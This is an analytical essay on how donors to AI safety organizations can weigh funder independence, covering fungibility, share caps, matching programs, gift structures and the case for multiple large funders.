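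The money might also sit in the main funder's account. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* models this problem for global health donations ("funging" is slang for one donor's money replacing another's). In the model, a large funder spends a fixed fraction of its starting capital each year until artificial general intelligence arrives, and whatever it hasn't spent by then does no good. If it spends 10% a year for four years, it spends only 40% of its starting capital, so the $250,000 that the main funder saved would produce an expected $100,000 of grants. Adding 16% of the gift for speech and survival brings its worth to about 56 cents on the dollar. Even with that premium, the donor would have done better to fund something that the main funder wasn't going to pay for.

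It is hard to say how far this applies to Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, so it is giving money away quickly. But Coefficient also says that its main constraint is staff time. If so, money it saves on one grantee may go unspent until staff have time to investigate another. Coefficient thinks money that organizations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and expand.

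A donor can avoid most of this uncertainty if the main funder agrees not to reduce its grant. The budget in the example then grows to $5.25 million, and the main funder's share falls to 76% rather than 75%. The independence premium is slightly lower, at 11%, but the donor knows what the $250,000 will buy.

### Money released by a share cap

An outside gift sometimes leads the main funder to give more. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top AI safety grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source like Good Ventures. If a grantee has reached its limit, it can't accept more from Good Ventures until it raises more elsewhere.

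Let *s* be the cap, *M* the main funder's grant and *O* the money from everyone else. The main funder's grant can be at most *s* times the total:

M ≤ s × (M + O)

Collecting the terms in *M* gives M × (1 − s) ≤ s × O, so the largest permitted grant is:

M = O × s / (1 − s)

Each extra outside dollar therefore lets the main funder give another s / (1 − s) dollars. The last column below assumes that the main funder's extra money does 20% more good at this organization than in its next best use.

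| Cap on the main funder's share | Released per outside dollar | Extra value of the outside gift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | 5% |
| 40% | $0.67 | 13% |
| 50% | $1.00 | 20% |
| 60% | $1.50 | 30% |
| 80% | $4.00 | 80% |

Looser caps release more money, even though they also leave the organization more dependent. The bottom row is especially doubtful because a $250,000 gift would bring in $1 million under an 80% cap, and few organizations could spend that much extra without moving on to weaker projects.

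The last column is much smaller than the middle one because the main funder would otherwise have spent the released money on something else. Take an organization that has $2.5 million from its main funder, $2.5 million from others and a 50% cap on the main funder's share. A new $250,000 gift releases another $250,000 from the main funder, but the benefit of releasing it is only the improvement over its alternative use. If that improvement is 20%, it is worth $50,000. Fundraisers who say the gift "doubled" credit the donor with the whole $250,000.

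The improvement could easily be smaller than 20%. In his 2025 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger says the organization has historically tried to allocate money so that an extra dollar does about the same amount of good wherever it goes. If Coefficient managed this perfectly, moving a dollar from one grantee to another would gain nothing. A cap can prevent this balance, because the funder has to stop giving to a strong grantee while further money would still do unusually well there. Berger also says that many of the best grants were far better than Coefficient's minimum standard. A strict cap on those grantees would forgo a lot of good, and an outside dollar that loosened it would be very valuable.

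While the cap binds, the organization's dependence on its main funder doesn't change. In the example, the main funder still provides half the budget as it grows from $5 million to $5.5 million, so the organization has $250,000 more to lose if it offends that funder. A donor can't add the 13% for speech to the 20% for released money, because the gift either reduces the main funder's share or draws in more of its money at the same share.

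### Whether the cap really binds

A cap on the main funder's share matters only if that funder wants to give more and either it or the organization will refuse to exceed the cap. Melanie Basnak, who works on Coefficient's grants to groups that raise money for effective charities, says Coefficient often limits its share deliberately to encourage diversification. When it pays for only part of a budget, it still thinks the organization deserves full funding. In that case, a dollar from another donor might lead Coefficient to give one more.

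However, she adds that Coefficient's share is ideally around 50% but in practice 70% to 100% for many newer grantees. If Coefficient is willing to fill the gap when nobody else does, the outside donor has replaced Coefficient's money, as in the first example, and hasn't released any extra funding. Those grantees work on fundraising rather than AI safety, but there are signs that the limits are soft in AI safety too. Coefficient has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double its support over the previous four, although it already accounted for nearly all of the donations Epoch lists.

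GiveWell's limit looks firmer. It originally capped its requests to Good Ventures at 20% of its operating budget. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) kept that cap for its work on top charities but raised it to 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project. The project was still part of GiveWell and had grown to about half of its expenses. When these caps were binding, each outside dollar for the charity research allowed Good Ventures to give another 25 cents, and each outside dollar for the Open Philanthropy Project allowed it to give another dollar. The two organizations have since separated, and GiveWell (2017), on a page updated in December 2025, still describes support from Coefficient and Good Ventures as capped at 20% of its operating expenses.

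An organization's self-imposed cap also indicates how it values independence. GiveWell treats a dollar from Good Ventures like any other up to its 20% cap, and would rather forgo the money beyond that. Presumably the harm from dependence rises more gradually, and a round number is used because it is easier to explain to a board.

Hoffman argues in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that when a single funder might threaten a charity's independence, the funder should address the problem case by case. That seems right for AI safety. Capping a funder's share of the budget at 50% might be well worth it for a watchdog, but for a group that trains researchers it withholds money and adds very little candor.

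The simplest check is to ask both the organization and its main funder whether the gift will increase, reduce or not change the funder's grant. If their answers differ, the donor should probably assume the grant will go down.

### What matching offers show

Funders sometimes formalize the same idea as a match. A funder that gives *r* dollars for each outside dollar supplies r / (1 + r) of the combined money, so its share is 50% under a one-to-one match and 67% under a two-to-one match.

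*EA Funds organisational update* announced in August 2023 that Open Philanthropy would match donations two to one, giving up to $3.5 million each to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to build the effective altruism movement. The match replaced a fixed grant, and its stated aims included making people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would still supply two thirds of the money raised through the match. The funds gained independence mostly because outside donors, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, decided how much each fund received.

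Open Philanthropy excluded very large donors from the match because their gifts might make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. Claire Zabel, who wrote part of the announcement for Open Philanthropy, said the matching money would otherwise probably go to other grantmaking projects in the same portfolio. So the donors' real leverage depended on how much more valuable the matching money was in these funds than in those projects, and was presumably much less than two to one.

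The results differed.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donations expected over the six months | $720,000 | $402,000 |
| Matching money claimed by December 21 | $3.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Donations needed to claim it | $1.75 million | $650,000 |

Both funds had beaten their forecasts with more than a month to go, which suggests that the match helped. But they had also just announced large funding gaps, and donors tend to give more in December, so the match wasn't the only cause. That week, another dollar to the Long-Term Future Fund released no matching funds, because other donors had used up the match, while another dollar to the EA Infrastructure Fund still released two dollars in matching funds, since that fund expected to miss its target.

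The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes a more elaborate system (the S-Process is how SFF chooses its grants). Applicants pick their own matching rate. SFF's examples are 25 cents, $1 and $4 for each outside dollar, and it suggests $1 as a default. The algorithm that divides up the money gives extra weight to applicants who ask for a match, using what SFF calls a "leverage multiplier". The multiplier is the expected value of a grant including the outside money attributed to the match, divided by its value without that money.

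If every dollar is equally useful and donors claim the whole match, the multiplier is 5 at the 25-cent rate, 2 at the default and 1.25 at the $4 rate. Those figures would greatly overstate the value of diversification. SFF counts donations people had already planned and donations from people who had never heard of the match, so some of the outside money would have arrived anyway. Increasing grantees' independence is one of SFF's stated goals, but the multiplier measures how much money a match brings in, so it would be just as high for a group with nothing controversial to say.

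SFF's eligibility rules do more for independence. A grantee can exclude a large regular donor from the match, so that it has to find new donors. SFF also won't match money that comes directly or indirectly from anyone funding the same round. Moskovitz is helping to fund the 2026 main round, so a grant from his foundation, Good Ventures, shouldn't qualify.

The matching money that a gift attracts can drop to zero within a single fundraiser, as it did at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in its December fundraiser. This was enough to claim all of a $1.6 million match from SFF, so the last $200,000 or so went unmatched. SFF supplied 47% of the combined $3.4 million.

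Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz supplied 61% of the total. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, so it is now much more likely to survive a bad year, even though its recent income is more concentrated than it was in December. Hardly anyone would have advised MIRI to refuse the money. A donor considering another $250,000 for MIRI should now expect a smaller survival gain than before, and perhaps a larger speech gain if MIRI comes to rely on Moskovitz for its next budget.

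### Coefficient's estimate of two to five times

Coefficient claims that outside donors can typically get two to five times as much for their money as Good Ventures gets from its marginal AI safety grant. That is far above anything in the first example, but the two estimates can both be right because they describe different gifts.

Coefficient compares grants it can recommend to an outside donor with the weakest AI safety grants that Good Ventures still makes. The recommended grants are the best of those Good Ventures can't or won't fund, plus some where a particular donor's name or nationality helps. In the first example, the new donor instead supports a group that Good Ventures would have funded anyway, so the donor's money in effect goes to Good Ventures' marginal grant. Adding the gains in speech and survival brings the gift's value to about 1.16 on Coefficient's scale. The value would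 be only 1.7 even if everything the organization contributes depended on candor. A gift of this kind could reach 2 only if self-censorship fell much faster than the example assumes.

A figure of three could come from something like this:

| Reason for the advantage | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures has declined a very good grant | 2.0 |
| Policymakers trust the group more with this donor | 1.3 |
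| The group can speak more freely | 1.15 |
| **Combined** | **3.0** |

This breakdown is hypothetical, and Coefficient published no calculation to check it against. But it shows that a multiplier of three is compatible with an independence premium of only 15%.

Matching might also account for part of the estimate. Coefficient mentions "implicit 'matches'" in which an outside dollar unlocks about one dollar from Good Ventures. Crediting the outside donor with both dollars would give a ratio of two before counting any other advantage. If the matched dollar counted only for its improvement over Good Ventures' next best use of it, the ratio would fall to perhaps 1.2. Coefficient doesn't say which method it used, so a donor relying on the number should ask.

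Coefficient is well placed to make the estimate because it sees both the grants Good Ventures makes and those it turns down, though it also wants these donors as clients. The estimate applies to gifts its staff can typically suggest, mainly to people who give at least $250,000 a year. A donor who picks an AI safety group from a list has no particular reason to expect the same extra value.

The figure also dates from October 2025, and much has changed since. If Good Ventures has moved to weaker grants as its giving grows, outside donors would have a bigger advantage. But other funders expect to spend more than five times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and some of that money will go to the same gaps that made the advantage so large. Coefficient also says it still turns down many good proposals, so its minimum standard may not have fallen much.

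For most donors, the best first step is to look for strong work that Good Ventures won't fund. Replacing Good Ventures' money at a group it already supports is usually second best, unless the group is a watchdog or something similar and the donor is truly independent. Ordinary differences in quality also easily outweigh a 16% premium. If a donor thinks another organization does 30% more good per dollar, that organization is the better choice even if its funding is already diverse.

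### Asking organizations for their own rate

No AI safety organization appears to have published how many of its main funder's dollars it would trade for one from another donor. Caps and matches come closest, but they only set how much one funder will give alongside another, not how much more the outside dollar is worth.

A donor could ask the organization, "Would you rather have $250,000 from us or $275,000 more from your main funder?" If the organization prefers the $250,000, the donor can raise the second figure until it changes its mind. An organization that switches at $290,000 values the outside money 16% more than its main funder's. One that would still refuse $500,000 either has a binding cap or is very worried about its independence, and the donor should find out which.

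The answer will be imperfect because the organization has an obvious reason to flatter the person offering the money. It will also leave out what the main funder could do elsewhere with the dollars it saves, and include benefits unrelated to speech, such as steadier income. Asking why the outside dollar is worth more would help separate those benefits from the ones related to speech. If the director can name a report that the group would have written differently, that is better support for a high premium than any percentage.

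A donor could also ask Coefficient, the main funder, for its view of the grantee and what it would do with the $250,000 if someone else paid. Coefficient doesn't publish its assessments of individual grantees, at least in the area where Basnak works, but she says it is always happy to discuss them with interested donors.

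## Choosing and structuring the gift, and other protections for independence

The estimates above treat every $250,000 gift alike, but the terms of a gift also affect a grantee's independence. A grantee that must apply again next spring risks losing funding if it annoys the donor, unlike one that has already received the money and expects no more.

### Restrictions, reserves and names

An unrestricted gift usually protects speech better than an earmarked one, because the organization can spend it on work that another funder has just dropped. The Ford Foundation's BUILD program gave 289 social justice organizations this kind of money for five years. Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues surveyed 110 of them in 2024 for *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (2025). 76% said the grant had helped them secure new funding, and 54% said it had helped persuade other funders to give for longer or with fewer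 restrictions. Flexible money from one funder can apparently widen a grantee's funding base. But Ford commissioned the survey, and 26 of the respondents were still waiting to hear whether it would fund them again.

US advocacy groups also have a legal reason to prefer unrestricted gifts. A private foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying, but a charity may use a foundation's general support to lobby, within legal limits.

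The main exception is an outspoken project inside a larger organization, such as Barry Lynn's program at New America. An earmark stops managers from spending the money elsewhere, though they can still close the project. A donor worried about this can ask for a clause that sends unspent money with the team if it leaves.

A gift to reserves gives an organization time to replace a funder who leaves. A gift of $250,000 covers 18 days of spending at the $5 million organization in the earlier example, but six months at a watchdog with a $500,000 budget. However, the money sits unused in the meantime, and other funders may conclude that the group already has enough. In the BUILD survey, 13% of grantees said this had happened to them. The donor should ask the main funder not to count the new reserves against its next grant.

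MacKenzie Scott's large gifts to nonprofits came with no restrictions on use and no deadline for spending. The median gift was $5 million, about three quarters of the recipient's previous yearly budget. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) found that two years later, recipients had twice as many months of reserves as comparable nonprofits. Of the 813 recipients surveyed, 39% had diversified their funding, and 10% had turned down at least one grant that didn't fit their values and strategy.

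The 10% figure comes closest to evidence about independence, but refusing a grant is different from publishing a report that a funder dislikes. Scott also chose organizations with stable finances, so they might have done better than their peers anyway. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which ran the study, had received $10 million from her, but it paid for the research with other donors' money.

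Anonymity protects a grantee's speech only if the grantee doesn't know who gave the money. A director who knows the donor can still be nervous about upsetting them, even if the public doesn't know who they are. But an evaluator that doesn't know its donors can't apply its own rules about lab money, and a watchdog with secret donors invites the questions that OpenAI's lawyers asked. For both, a named donor who stays out of the work is usually better. A group that trains researchers can accept anonymous money more safely.

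A pooled fund puts a manager between the donor and the grantee, so one offended donor can't easily end a grant. But the manager can end it, and may share the main funder's opinions. A donor from outside the field therefore adds more independence by giving directly, if they have time to assess grantees. If a donor has a stake in a lab, giving through a pooled fund hides that connection but doesn't remove it.

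### Five donors for a year or one donor for five

Suppose a watchdog needs $1 million a year. It could raise $200,000 from each of five donors who decide every year whether to renew, or accept an irrevocable five-year commitment from a single donor. It wants to publish a report that it values at $30,000. Any donor who dislikes the report has a 10% chance of leaving. The watchdog could replace half of a lost $200,000 gift, but only a quarter of the full $1 million if it lost it all at once.

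| Who might leave | Expected loss of next year's money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five donors | $10,000 | Publishes |
| Any of the five, deciding separately | $50,000 | Silent |
| All five together | $75,000 | Silent |
| The five-year donor, in years one to four | $0 | Publishes |
| The five-year donor, in year five | $75,000 | Silent |

A five-year commitment from one donor protects a watchdog's freedom to publish a report better than five one-year donors do if several of the five would object to it. If only one would object, the five donors protect that freedom better, because the watchdog can then speak every year, including the fifth. Having five donors also protects the watchdog better if a donor runs out of money.

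The zeros are right only if the watchdog doesn't think about renewal until the last year. If it expects the donor to hold a grudge, it may go quiet in year three or four. Uncertainty about renewal also affected BUILD grantees. According to Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 38% said in 2024 that it had disrupted their planning, up from 25% in 2021, and 19% said the program had made them more dependent on Ford. Devex's *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn’t* reports that Ford has since discontinued BUILD but plans to make most of its other grants more flexible.

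A donor can avoid the fifth-year problem by extending a five-year grant by one year every year. The watchdog then always has at least four years of guaranteed money, which gives it time to find a replacement if the donor stops. Alternatively, the donor can say at the start that there will be no second grant, and keep to that.

An irrevocable gift should also be paid at the start, either to the grantee or to an independent account, because a promise is worth little if the donor goes bankrupt. The drawback is that the donor can't get the money back if the organization becomes bad at its job. The agreement can reasonably let the donor end the gift for fraud or the loss of charitable status, but an exit for "reputational harm" would restore the donor's leverage over the organization.

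Few grantees are offered unrestricted funding for several years. Buteau's *Multiyear General Operating Support* explains that foundations face no great barrier to giving it, but most haven't made it a priority. A donor with less money than the existing funders can therefore still offer something scarce.

### Protections that need no new funder

The cheapest protection is a written right to publish. The funder may see a draft and correct factual errors within, say, two weeks, but can't otherwise edit, delay or block it, and the grantee may disclose the agreement. This takes a few hours of a lawyer's time, and the grantee may lose a funder or client who refuses to sign. Such an agreement would have prevented Epoch AI's trouble over FrontierMath, but it doesn't oblige anyone to renew the grant.

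Conflict rules and recusal have greater drawbacks in a small field, where the person with the conflict is often the one who knows the subject best, so recusal may mean a slower or worse decision. Under Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, the legal team decides which of an investigator's declared ties require action, partly based on whether another suitable reviewer is available. The policy covers the organization's team members and also bars them from trading in companies on a restricted list. The published summary doesn't mention the investments of the donors to whom they recommend grants. Grantees can publish their own rules, as METR does, but then they have to turn down some gifts.

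A share cap can be very expensive. An organization with $4 million from its main funder and $1 million from others would shrink to $2 million if it imposed a 50% cap overnight. Lowering the cap over several years would be better. Grantees can't all do this unless other funders give more. If every AI safety grantee had enforced a 50% cap in 2025 and the other funders had given the same amounts, Coefficient could have given at most $157 million instead of $409 million. Likewise, moving an existing AI safety donor from one group to another makes the second group less dependent on Coefficient but the first one more dependent.

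A board that the funder doesn't appoint can defend a director who upsets the funder. But the organization loses some advice, and perhaps some enthusiasm, from the funder. A board that chooses its own successors can also become insular, with nobody outside able to correct it.

Of the ways to structure a gift, an endowment protects independence most. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on AI, received a large unconditional gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021 and uses part of it as an endowment. According to FLI's *Finances*, Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and FLI refuses money from AI companies and governments.

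A table of funder shares would badly misrepresent how independent the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, supplied 99% of its revenue, so its effective number of funders is about one. But the foundation is a related organization (separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind LessWrong). FLI's executive director sits on its board, and it presumably holds the endowment. FLI therefore seems more independent of its funder than most groups that score three are of theirs, though a careful donor would still ask who else controls the foundation.

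FLI recorded no fundraising costs that year and gave $26.7 million to other charities. Its grant to PauseAI US shows that an endowed group can support critics whom other funders turn down. But the endowment doesn't remove personal ties. Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, sits on FLI's five-person board and follows the same conflict-of-interest rules as the other directors.

Few donors can afford to endow a large organization. An organization that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs $125 million to cover a $5 million annual budget forever. If the donor expects the crucial decisions about AI to be made within ten years, most of that money would stay locked up until after they were made. A fund designed to be spent over ten years needs less than half as much. With either kind of fund, the organization no longer has to persuade anyone that its work is good, which is a drawback if the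 work gets worse.

### Whether two Coefficient Givings beat one

Jack Lewars argued in 2026 that the field as a whole would be better off with two funders the size of Coefficient Giving than with one twice as large. With one funder, he argues, a single program officer's mistake can force a grantee to close, and a scandal or a fall in the value of one fortune can hurt everyone in the field. He also thinks one organization is unlikely to be good at making both $100,000 grants to new groups and $100 million grants to established ones.

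His best point may be a practical one. He doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, and he expects the new AI fortunes to supply far more than Coefficient and GiveWell could spend at that pace. If he is right, some of the money in a bigger Coefficient would sit unspent. Coefficient's own complaint about staff time supports him, although its $352 million of commitments in August suggests it can speed up.

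The earlier model of self-censorship supports him only if the two funders differ. Suppose a $10 million organization gets 40% of its income from each and could replace half of either grant. If one of them might object to a report, the organization faces an expected loss of $200,000. That is less than the $300,000 the statement was worth in the earlier example, so the organization would still publish it. If both funders would leave together, the organization is no freer than it would be with one dominant funder.

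Lewars concedes that a new grantmaker would probably make worse grants at first, lose economies of scale and poach staff from the old one. An independence premium of 13% would be cancelled out if the second Coefficient's grants were about 12% worse. The 53% premium estimated for watchdogs would be cancelled out if they were 35% worse. These figures exclude the value of correcting the first funder's mistakes, but they suggest that a new grantmaker should start with watchdogs and leave researcher training to people who already know that work.

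He also admits that both funders might hire from the same small pool and end up with the same opinions, but says there are plenty of capable people elsewhere, including about 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This answer works better for global health than for AI safety, because aid workers can manage grants and check budgets, but few can judge a test of an AI model. Former regulators, auditors and political staff would bring more of what AI safety funders lack.

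Coordination is a smaller problem. Two funders may each make a large grant to the same group without knowing about the other's, and avoiding this takes time. A shared list of pending grants would prevent most of the waste, but if funders also share their opinions of each grantee, one funder's bad impression can spread to the rest.

Lewars takes the unilateralist's curse most seriously. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes well-meaning people who can each act alone and who each estimate an action's value with random error. A harmful action goes ahead if the most optimistic person overestimates its value enough. With *N* independent funders, each with a chance *p* of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

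In one of their examples, the project's true value is −1 and the typical error (one standard deviation) is 1, so *p* is 16%. The last column below applies the same method to a project with a value of +1.

| Independent funders | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 93% | Almost 100% |

Adding a second funder raises the chances of funding the harmful project and the good one by 13 points each, so it does no net harm if the two kinds of project are equally common. The next thirteen funders raise the harmful project's chance by another 63 points and the good one's by less than 3. Lewars tries to reassure readers that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, but in this model fifteen is far too many unless they talk to one another or become more cautious. Real funders' errors overlap,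 which weakens both the curse and the case for having several funders.

The original paper's remedies include giving the decision to one person, although Lewars says they don't. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting only the tallest member of the group decide would lift the curse. But they dislike this rule because it doesn't protect against that person's errors, which is close to Lewars's point. A majority vote does better in their model. Funders who can't confer can also raise their standards. Under the paper's assumptions, each of four funders should back a project only if it looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing.

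His last reply, that nobody can talk a lone funder out of a mistake, is too strong. Good Ventures partly reversed its 2024 withdrawal after a year of criticism.

The unilateralist's curse matters most for irreversible harm, such as that from publishing a dangerous technique. It is a poor reason to reject an outspoken watchdog, because most funders might dislike the watchdog for being right about them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether following the majority would have served humanity well in the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his colleagues presumably thought he shouldn't. Funders could sensibly consult each other about dangerous research and still decide separately whether to fund critics.

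A more serious problem with Lewars's plan is that his possible new funders include a foundation for each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, and an evaluator of Anthropic's models would have to count all seven as one source.

### How diversification fails

Diversification can use up the staff time it was meant to protect. In the earlier example, winning and keeping a donor cost $12,500, and the gift was worth an extra 16% before that cost, so any gift below about $78,000 would cost more to win than its diversity adds. A small donor can avoid this by not asking for special reports or meetings. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that Scott's recipients increased their fundraising spending by 40% within two years, while comparable nonprofits' spending barely changed. That may have been a good investment, but a board should check whether the director now spends more time with donors than with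 researchers.

Having many donors can also make an organization blander. The warning signs are drafts that go to funders before the board sees them, and a yearly plan with one project for each donor's favorite subject. If a project can't start until five donors have agreed to pay, the most pessimistic one can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group can go ahead alone.

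A new funder's money sometimes comes from the same fortune as an existing funder's. An organization may not notice this until several grants shrink in the same quarter, when it is too late to look for other funders.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is the field's clearest example of a new funder failing. Its foundation had become a second large source of money for many AI safety groups that year. When FTX went bankrupt, the foundation's grantmaking team resigned, and grantees lost money they had been promised. The company's new managers then asked recipients to return gifts. Lewars notes that the damage was severe even though FTX supplied a fairly small part of the field's money.

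A group that adds a new funder can end up more dependent on its main funder than before if the new one collapses. Suppose a group gets all of its $3 million budget from one funder, then wins $2 million a year from a new one and hires enough staff to spend it. Its main funder's share falls from 100% to 60%. If the new funder collapses, the share goes back to 100%, and the group must ask its main funder for another $2 million or dismiss two fifths of its staff. While it faces that choice, it is unlikely to criticize its main funder publicly.

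A board can check for this danger by calculating the main funder's share with and without the newest donor, and can guard against it by hiring permanent staff only with money it has already received. The same precautions apply to the gifts expected from Anthropic's employees in 2027. A grantee can't sell a pledge, though it can sell shares the day it receives them.
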